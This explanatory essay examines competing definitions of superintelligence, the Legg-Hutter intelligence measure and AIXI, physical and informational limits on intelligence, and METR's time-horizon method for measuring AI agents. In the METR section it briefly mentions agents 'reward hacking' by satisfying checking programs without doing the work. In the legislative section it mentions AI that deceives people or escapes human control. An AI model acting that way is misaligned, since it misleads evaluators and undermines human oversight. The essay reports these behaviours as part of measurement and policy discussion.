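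A large lead over humans is also hard to measure. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) shows that a test cannot confirm differences in performance smaller than its margin of error. If human judges can no longer distinguish a very good proof strategy from a brilliant one, they can't tell whether a machine is slightly or vastly better than they are.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of lead over humans counts as superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. Bostrom would count a large enough lead in speed, but Chalmers would not.

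### One system or many copies

A million copies of an AI that does any office job as well as a typical employee could translate a library in a day, which no person could do alone. But they might never prove a theorem that needs an idea no typical employee could have.

Each copy on its own is at the human level. Genewein and colleagues count the copies as one system, but to qualify as superintelligence, that system would still have to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually every task. It would probably win on translation and lose on difficult mathematics. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires a system to far outperform existing organisations, which include companies with more than a million employees.

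Counting copies of an AI doesn't show how capable the group is, because a million copies also differ from a million people in ways that could help or hurt. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn at high speed, so the other copies could soon know what one discovers. But copies may have the same blind spots. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies have the same accuracy but always make the same mistakes, their vote will be right only 60% of the time.

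Some commercial claims even treat the number of users as a measure of power. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that ChatGPT was in a sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" (The Washington Times, 2025), citing the hundreds of millions of people who relied on it. A popular search engine would also be powerful by that standard, and the number of users is little evidence of whether the model could outthink anyone.

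### Whether people may use tools

Whether AI outperforms people depends partly on which tools the people may use. Companies that design airliners use computers, and increasingly AI. If people may use only pencil and paper, machines passed them at arithmetic long ago. If they may use the same AI that is being tested, it can hardly ever beat them, because they can match it by submitting its answers as their own. It could win only if they overruled it when it was right, or slowed it down.

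Altman has given different thresholds for superintelligence. In September 2025, he said AI would start to feel like superintelligence when it made scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, according to Angelo (2026), he said superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive could. In an interview quoted by Windows Central, his "candidate definition" was a system that does a better job as president, chief executive or head of a very large laboratory than any person can "even with the assistance of AI".

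A system could meet the first standard years before the last. A single proof that people could not have found would meet the first, though it would be hard to show that they could not have found it, rather than that they had not found it yet. To meet the last, the machine would have to do better without a human in charge, even one with excellent AI advisers.

### The moving baseline

The comparison with people also changes over time. Elaine Rich, who wrote an early AI textbook, defined the field as research into getting computers to do whatever people currently do better. Ng calls this definition "temporally contingent", because what it covers depends on the date. "Better than humans" has the same weakness. As people's tools improve, a machine that would have been superhuman in 2010 might be merely useful in 2030.

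The date when an AI matches experts can depend heavily on whether the experts' output is also growing. Suppose an AI now does half as much as an expert in some field and improves by 20% a year. If the expert's output stays fixed, the AI catches up in just under four years. If better tools raise the expert's output by 10% a year, the AI needs about eight years. If they raise it by 20% a year, the AI never catches up. The last case is plausible, because the tools that raise experts' output increasingly include AI itself.

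An author can keep the human benchmark from moving by limiting people to the technology of a fixed date, as Genewein and colleagues do with 2010. But nobody can now assemble ten thousand experts who know only what people knew in 2010, so the comparison is hypothetical. A fixed date also becomes less relevant to practical decisions over time. An employer deciding whether to replace staff, for example, will compare the machine with staff who have this year's tools.

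People also change their ideas about what counts as intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people treated chess as a stand-in for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and gave it much less weight afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss each ability as mechanical once a machine has it, to keep humans special. Researchers who proposed a numerical definition of AGI complain that the term is a "constantly moving goalpost", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*.

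People sometimes raise the standard out of vanity because a machine has met it, but sometimes they drop a test because they have learned that it was a poor one. Before 1997, it was reasonable to guess that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would also be able to do many other things. Deep Blue beat the champion that year but couldn't do those other things, which showed that chess was a poor test of general ability.

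### Jaggedness and the missing moment

AI ability is jagged, meaning that it is stronger in some fields than in others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are. If AI improved evenly, it would pass the human level in every field at about the same time, and the choices above would shift the date of superintelligence only a little.

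Suppose an AI overtakes the best experts in mathematics in 2026, programming in 2028, research planning in 2033 and negotiation in 2041. Someone who requires it to surpass experts in only one important field would date superintelligence to 2026. Someone who requires most fields would choose 2033, and someone who requires all of them would choose 2041. None of them is wrong about the AI, because they agree on all four dates and there is no further fact about when it became superintelligent.

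The disagreement over what counts as superintelligence goes beyond the ordinary vagueness of words like "dusk". No one can name the minute when dusk turns into night, but everyone agrees that the sky is getting darker and that midnight is night. If a law needs a precise time, legislators can choose one, such as an hour after sunset, and nobody will object much. "Superintelligence" is also vague in this way, since nobody can say exactly how much better counts as "far" better.

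The larger dispute is more like an argument over which of two cities is bigger, when one has more people and the other covers more land. Exact figures won't settle it, because the two sides are measuring different things. One way to tell this kind of dispute from a vague boundary is to give both sides complete information about several AI systems and ask them to rank the systems. If the rankings match and the sides differ only on where to draw the line, the boundary is vague, and agreeing on a number will settle the matter. If one side ranks system A above system B and the other ranks B above A, they disagree about what to measure, and no cut-off can reconcile them.

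### Is generality the wrong target?

One response is to abandon the idea of general intelligence altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for this. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, is a co-author. The paper criticizes the term AGI, but its argument also applies to any definition of superintelligence that requires superiority in every domain.

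Goldfeder and colleagues begin with humans, whom most authors treat as the model of general intelligence. Evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, so walking and seeing come more easily to them than chess. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans, since a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write. In their view, people think of themselves as general because they cannot perceive the problems they are unable to solve.

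They then argue that no machine could be truly general either, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning or search method works best on every possible problem. A system with finite energy that spread it over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They conclude that no system could meet a definition that covers all possible tasks, and that a definition that covers only human tasks isn't general. They cite AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one domain can achieve, and think that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

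Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

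That answer is correct about the fraction, but the chess example doesn't fully support its conclusion. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people have a low ceiling at chess. Generality depends on how many different things people can learn, even if they do each one only moderately well. Chess is evidence of that breadth, because evolution didn't prepare anyone for it and people learned it anyway, along with calculus and air traffic control.

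The theorem also has less force than it seems to. It treats all possible problems alike, including countless patternless ones that nobody would want to solve. The problems people care about share much structure, which one system can exploit in many fields. Claude is a general-purpose model, yet Genewein and colleagues credit it with a candidate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some computing problems must take to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common. They also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Someone who judges a system by what it can do would call that a general intelligence.

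Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly it learns, so a system doesn't need to have mastered everything in advance. But learning speeds differ from task to task, so a single score again needs weights. If one system learns mathematics in a day and negotiation in a year, and another takes a month over each, their ranking depends on how much each task counts. The definition doesn't supply these weights. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined usefulness or said how to determine a task's importance, and leave both to other work.

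This leaves a more limited conclusion, that "general" always means general over some list of tasks, and that the list of tasks humans can do has no special standing in nature. Goertzel similarly calls the human level "an arbitrary point". People still have good reason to care about it, since it is where machines begin to outdo them.

### Can intelligence be left as a continuum?

Genewein and colleagues argue that if intelligence is a continuum, researchers don't need a precise threshold for superintelligence, only a rough idea of where it lies and confidence that it is well above AGI.

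This works for describing the direction of change. A researcher can study whether more computing power or better algorithms will make AI more capable without deciding where superintelligence begins, just as a doctor can tell that a patient's fever is rising without an agreed definition of "high fever". It also works for comparing two systems when one is better at everything.

A continuum works less well for jagged systems, because it puts every system on a single line, and somebody has to choose the weights that determine each system's position. The Legg-Hutter score, the theoretical measure Genewein and colleagues have in mind, averages performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to simpler ones. A task's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so a task that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. This rule is principled,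 but it doesn't reflect how much people value the task. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest", but somebody would then have to decide which tasks those are.

The reply that superintelligence is a matter of degree fails when people need a yes or a no. Two people who bet on whether it will arrive by 2030 need to know who won. If building it were a crime, a court would have to decide whether a defendant had done so.

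The best-documented case is a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft invested in 2019 under terms that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives no way to check "most". In December 2024 the press reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies instead counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. A system could pass such a test by selling enough advertising and fail it despite curing cancer free of charge, because the test measures profits rather than capability.

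In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The agreement did not settle how the panel would decide, a problem *Scientific American* raised at the time. In April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives Microsoft a licence through 2032 and continues OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Although the companies had billions of dollars at stake and strong reasons to define AGI, they tried a profit test and then an expert panel before settling on fixed dates.

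A proposed American law shows how an unsettled definition can cause problems when criminal penalties depend on it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) summarises a bill that would punish people who develop superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison. Instead of the all-inclusive definition in Trump's executive order, the bill uses its own, which covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities on a wide variety of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the same ban as applying to AI that "exceeds" human cognition. The difference matters because most authors call a machine that only matches people AGI.

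The summary also doesn't specify which humans AI is to be compared with. If it means typical adults, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify. If it means the best experts, a defendant could point to the many kinds of work where those models still fall short.

The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to *Roll Call*, it also bans certain "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons or deceiving people. These parts look more workable because a regulator can test for a particular dangerous ability without first defining intelligence. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines superintelligence partly by long-term autonomy and the potential to modify itself to escape human control, according to a summary by Congress Docket. But it identifies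 the "advanced" systems it would regulate by a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which an inspector can check, although it is only a rough guide to ability.

### Who gains from a wide or narrow definition

Money and politics give some people reasons to stretch or narrow the term. Under the original Microsoft agreement, OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition of AGI and Microsoft from a strict one. There is no public evidence that either company bent the definition for this reason. Musser reports that OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its Astra model, but by then payments between the companies no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

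Companies also compete for investors and staff. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Milmo and Kerr in August 2025 that the rush to claim superintelligence "reflects more about competitive positioning than actual technical breakthroughs". Mark Zuckerberg had recently said that superintelligence was "now in sight". *The Washington Times* noted Altman's financial interest when it reported his comparison of ChatGPT with every human who has ever lived. But companies don't always choose the easiest standard. Altman's candidate definition, in which people may use AI, is one of the harder ones to meet.

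President Trump wanted a grander name for openly political reasons. *Roll Call* reported that at the United Nations he called AI a race, said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and claimed that the United States was well ahead. According to Giella, he has since said that people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" are "the enemy". Just before the executive order, Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language distorts people's understanding of the technology and derails policy. Sinha makes the same complaint about safety warnings that describe superintelligent machines escaping human control.

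These incentives help explain why the word has spread so widely and taken on so many meanings in public, but they don't explain why researchers disagree. In the early 2010s, Chalmers and Bostrom already differed over whether speed counts, and neither was selling a model.

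## Is there an upper limit to intelligence, and is it near the human level?

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, places a theoretical end point on its continuum of intelligence. The end point comes from an earlier paper by two of its co-authors, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines intelligence with a single formula. The formula implies that intelligence has a maximum, but it does not show how close people are to it.

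### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the exchange repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and earns a dollar if it was right. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. The agent's score is

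Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |
| μ | One environment, including the rewards it pays |
| Σ | The sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
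| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine" |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, because the weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that IQ tests rely on the same principle. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

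Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In each, the agent chooses twice between a left and a right button and earns 1/2 for each correct press. The correct presses are left-left in A, right-right in B and right-left in C. The agent sees its reward after each press but doesn't know which environment it is in.

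| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.3125 |
| Presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.4375 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5625 |
| Presses left, then left again if rewarded and right if not | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.625 |

The last agent first bets on A, the game with the most weight. If it gets a reward, the game is A. If it doesn't, the game must be B or C, and the agent bets on B because B has twice the weight of C. Its score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.625, and no strategy does better. Only an agent that knew the game in advance could earn the full 0.875.

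AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, applies this strategy to all computable environments. It gives each one a starting probability equal to its weight and updates the probabilities after every observation. It calculates the expected future reward of every course of action and chooses the one with the highest. No agent has a higher score than AIXI, although others beat it in particular environments, just as the agent that always presses left beats the best agent in game C.

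So the score has a maximum, and agents cannot improve without limit on this scale. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the maximum is below 1 because in some environments every agent earns nothing. They also prove that agents a computer could run can get arbitrarily close to the maximum, though none can reach it. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's early moves in an enormous table. This shows that such agents exist in principle, but gives no practical way to build one.

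AI could therefore keep improving forever on this scale, but in ever smaller steps. The ceiling exists partly because Legg and Hutter capped the reward in every environment at 1. If researchers instead counted how many times an agent had halved its distance from the maximum, the scores of the same series of agents could rise without limit.

Some proposed scales of intelligence have no upper limit. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks agents by the infinite numbers they can name. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, mathematicians continue counting with a number called ω, then ω + 1, and then ever larger "ordinals". No program can print exactly the set of ordinals that programs can describe, so for any machine that names only genuine ordinals, another can name a larger one. The proposal depends on a conjecture that each further step takes more intelligence.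 If that is right, no machine is the most intelligent on this scale.

The Legg-Hutter formula doesn't show where people fall on its scale either. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain specialises in processing signals from human senses. They thought a person's score might not be much higher than that of some learning programs.

### Objections to the measure

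Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would mean trying all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. They suggest estimating the score from a sample of simulated environments, using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) address this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledge that building such a test is not straightforward. Programs can also approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues warn that in brute-force versions, steady gains in intelligence require very rapid growth in computing power.

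A more serious problem is that the score depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Suppose a different machine makes B the simplest game in the example above and A the most complex, so the weights become 1/8 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for C. The agent that had the best score now earns 0.375, which is worse than pressing at random. Always pressing right, previously the worst strategy in the table, now earns 0.625.

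Legg and Hutter considered this a minor issue, because a translation program of fixed length lets one machine run programs written for another. Switching machines can therefore add at most the translator's length to the complexity of any environment. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI almost certain that departing from a fixed routine will mean zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine as long as the reward is tolerable, so it never learns that this belief is false. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing. Measured on another machine, an AIXI like this can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, even one that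 does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

These machines are contrived, so one response is to look for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests requiring the score to be symmetric. Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric choice of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly 1/2. But fixing the random agent's score still does not determine the ranking. In the example, the random agent scores 0.4375 on both machines, yet the best agent differs between them.

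Another response is to improve AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more can keep it from getting stuck with bad starting assumptions. This helps the agent learn, but the measure still depends on the machine.

Critics also question the preference for simplicity. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They observe that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less. According to *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), choosing the simplest policies is neither necessary nor sufficient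 for learning from as few examples as possible.

Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if nearly all of them are very small, so some environments must have tiny weights, but these need not be the complex ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, found that AIXI's prediction method succeeds because it gives every computable possibility some weight, and he doubts that its preference for simplicity adds anything. If the correct explanation starts with a weight of 1/8, the method loses at most 3 bits more in total than a predictor that knew the answer, however long the sequence and however complex the explanation.

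Some agent will have the highest score whatever the weights are, so there is still a ceiling. But these objections undermine claims about which agents are close to it.

The score may also be a poor guide to usefulness. Legg and Hutter reason that the chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a crude program that only records which actions have led to rewards, because the crude program can exploit simple patterns in many environments. AlphaFold would presumably score as low as Deep Blue, although biologists have far more use for it than for the crude program. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that researchers can only measure intelligence over a defined range of tasks, and that human-relevant tasks are the only range they can meaningfully assess at present.

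*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a more practical formula, which scores each task on a finite list from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum. This sum also has a maximum, but reaching it may only mean that the listed tasks can't measure further improvement.

### Limits on any agent

Other limits apply however people measure intelligence. As some problems grow, solving them exactly requires an infeasible amount of computation. Genewein and colleagues give perfect chess as an example, because it would require an exhaustive search of the tree of possible moves. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that examined a billion billion positions a second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to go through them all.

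Chess programs already beat every human while searching only a tiny fraction of those positions, so this limit matters less than it seems. Most known results of this kind concern exact solutions in the worst case. Evidence that a problem has no good approximate solution either would be more informative about what AI cannot do, but Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about that. Some of the supposed limits are only conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI may already have refuted.

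Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors grow quickly. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy would require initial measurements about a thousand times as precise, and forecasting 60 days further ahead would require about a billion times the precision. A better model of the atmosphere would help only up to a point, because no amount of intelligence can make up for missing measurements.

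Missing information is also a problem in systems that aren't chaotic. Dominitz and Manski note that more than 40% of people in a major American household survey don't report their income. If exactly 40% don't answer, and half of those who do answer earn more than $60,000, the true share above that figure could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the others earn that much, to 70%, if they all do. Surveying a million more people with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range. That would take another kind of data, such as tax records, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will do better than humans at this. An AI might think of a better source of data, but it would still have to collect the data.

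Physics limits how fast any computer can run and how little energy it can use. No signal can travel faster than light, so a message needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world along the surface. A mind spread across the planet could not coordinate all its parts any faster. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit.

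The human brain is probably nowhere near these limits. Its nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while light is 2.5 million times as fast. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the limit set by Landauer's principle. By rough estimates, its connections carry up to about 10¹⁵ signals a second. Even if each signal is counted as a thousand bit erasures, the limit is thousands of times higher than the brain's rate.

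Experiments take time too. A study of how many patients survive for five years lasts five years, unless researchers can find an early sign that reliably predicts survival or simulate the disease accurately enough.

Finally, humans already perform as well as possible at some tasks, though not at chess. Two careful players of noughts and crosses will always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. In the coin game described earlier, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time if the coins are fair, and no amount of thought can improve on that.

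### The case for passing the human level

These limits leave plenty of room above the human level in many kinds of work, but they don't show that AI will get there. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. They argue that digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power, while the human brain stays much the same.

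One advantage of an AI is that once it has learned a job, its owner can copy everything it has learned and start the copy on any suitable computer, whereas training another surgeon takes more than a decade. The owner can also pause the AI, back it up or move it to better hardware.

AI can also gain speed from faster chips, or from more chips if the work can be done in parallel. Its memory can grow in a similar way. Current models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet.

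The greatest difference between people and AI systems may be how they share what they learn. People have to put their experience into words, and others have to spend time learning from them. Identical AI systems can average the changes that training makes to their weights, so each benefits from the experience of all. A thousand copies working for one day could pool almost three years of experience. Sharing experience doesn't always work, because an AI that studies a record of another's decisions may not learn to make such decisions itself.

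These advantages make it unlikely that AI will stop improving at exactly the human level on work that many copies can share, or that mainly needs speed and memory. They don't guarantee better ideas, since the copies may all miss the same things. They also depend on developers being able to afford more computing power.

The ability to exchange vast amounts of data might even be a handicap for machines. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little. A machine with this ability has less need to simplify, and might never learn to do it as well. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they consider it unclear whether this is enough.

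### The abstraction barrier

Current models learn mostly from material made by people, which already describes the world in human concepts such as "force" and "gene". Alexander Lerchner, another co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, suggests this could create an "abstraction barrier". Models might use superhuman speed and memory to combine human concepts but never come up with fundamentally new ones. He argues that computation alone cannot discover such concepts, because discovering them requires an agent that experiences the world and can connect physical reality to symbols.

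Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only science from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that this model could work out general relativity, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but nobody in 1600 could have worked out general relativity from books either. It took many people about three centuries, and they needed telescopes and other instruments to get information that was not in any library. A fairer comparison would let the model make observations, run experiments and build on its own results for a long time. Researchers could try a smaller version by training a model only on text from before a particular discovery, then giving it the discoverers' experimental data to see whether it reached the same idea.

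There is already evidence that AI can go beyond what people know. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself. Genewein and colleagues credit OpenAI's models with proving that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

But AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, and human mathematicians had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem in terms of existing concepts. Neither achievement required a system to study raw measurements of the physical world and introduce a concept as new as "force" once was. So these achievements count against the claim that AI can only repeat human knowledge, but they don't refute Lerchner's narrower claim.

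If the barrier exists, groups of AI systems might still get past the human level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large numbers of AI systems could together become superintelligent even if none could alone. This is plausible for problems that can be solved with existing concepts. It is harder to see how a group could solve a problem that requires a new concept if none of its members could form that concept.

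Whether AI can overcome this barrier depends largely on what counts as experiencing the world. If cameras, robots and the results of experiments are enough, developers could overcome it by training AI through interaction with the world. If experience requires consciousness, and computers cannot be conscious, more training would not help.

Even if engineers could remove the barrier, AI would have to test its new concepts against reality. It might propose a thousand theories about a disease in an hour, but the cells needed to test them would still take days to grow. Progress would then depend on the pace of experiments, but there would be no particular reason for it to stop at the human level.

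## Do measurements of AI agents show a plateau?

As of late 2026, two of the most widely followed measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, show no plateau. Scores on one famous mathematics test have stopped rising, but only because the best model now solves almost every problem. It is much harder to tell from the data how long the improvement will last.

### How METR measures a time horizon

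METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, the original collection had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that took a person up to 30 seconds, 97 took between about a minute and 30 hours, and 7 were complex AI research tasks that took at least eight hours. The version METR released in January 2026 has 228.

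METR then finds out how long each task takes a human expert. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people usually attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is 5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

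Next, METR connects the AI model to its tools and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on every task, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Staff look for "reward hacks", in which the agent satisfies the checking program without doing the work, and rescore those attempts where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

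METR then fits a curve that predicts *p*, the agent's chance of success, from *t*, the number of minutes the task takes a human:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 for an 80% chance and 1 to 1 for a 50% chance. On the right, log₂(*t*) is the number of doublings between one minute and *t*, so it is 5 for a 32-minute task. Fitting the model sets α and β to the values that best match the recorded successes and failures. With a larger β, the odds of success fall more steeply as tasks get longer.

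When the chance of success is 50%, the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂(*t*) equals α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if the fitted values are α = 3 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

| Time the task takes a human | Predicted chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% |
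| 8 minutes | 77% |
| 32 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 23% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 8% |

The same curve gives horizons for other levels of reliability. This agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about six and a half minutes, a fifth of its headline horizon.

To find the trend, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The logistic curve in METR's method describes how success falls with task length, and doesn't assume that progress will level off over time. METR doesn't assume exponential growth when it estimates the horizons either. As Drew Nguyen and Fithian point out, it doesn't use release dates in those estimates, so the growth is a finding about the models.

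METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeats the calculation many times, each time with a different random selection from its own tasks and runs, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour time horizon measure a task's difficulty for people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR counts 40 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 40 times, not as a 40-hour task, because 40 people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another fault.

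An agent can succeed 50% of the time on tasks of a given length by always completing half of them, by having an even chance on each, or by some mix of the two. METR found a mix for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

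METR's human experts are also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who need longer than someone who already knows the program. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held for an agent with a 40-hour horizon in software, its horizon for visual computer work would be between 24 minutes and an hour. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so the fields differ more in how capable agents are than in how fast they improve.

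METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though that would be more useful to anyone who needs a dependable agent. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

### The results up to November 2026

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds to around an hour. Later models extended the series. In January 2026, METR revised its method and tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

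The table lists results for some leading models on the revised tasks. The first five rows are from the January release, Cotra gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, so its later figures for the older models may differ from those shown here.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
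| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
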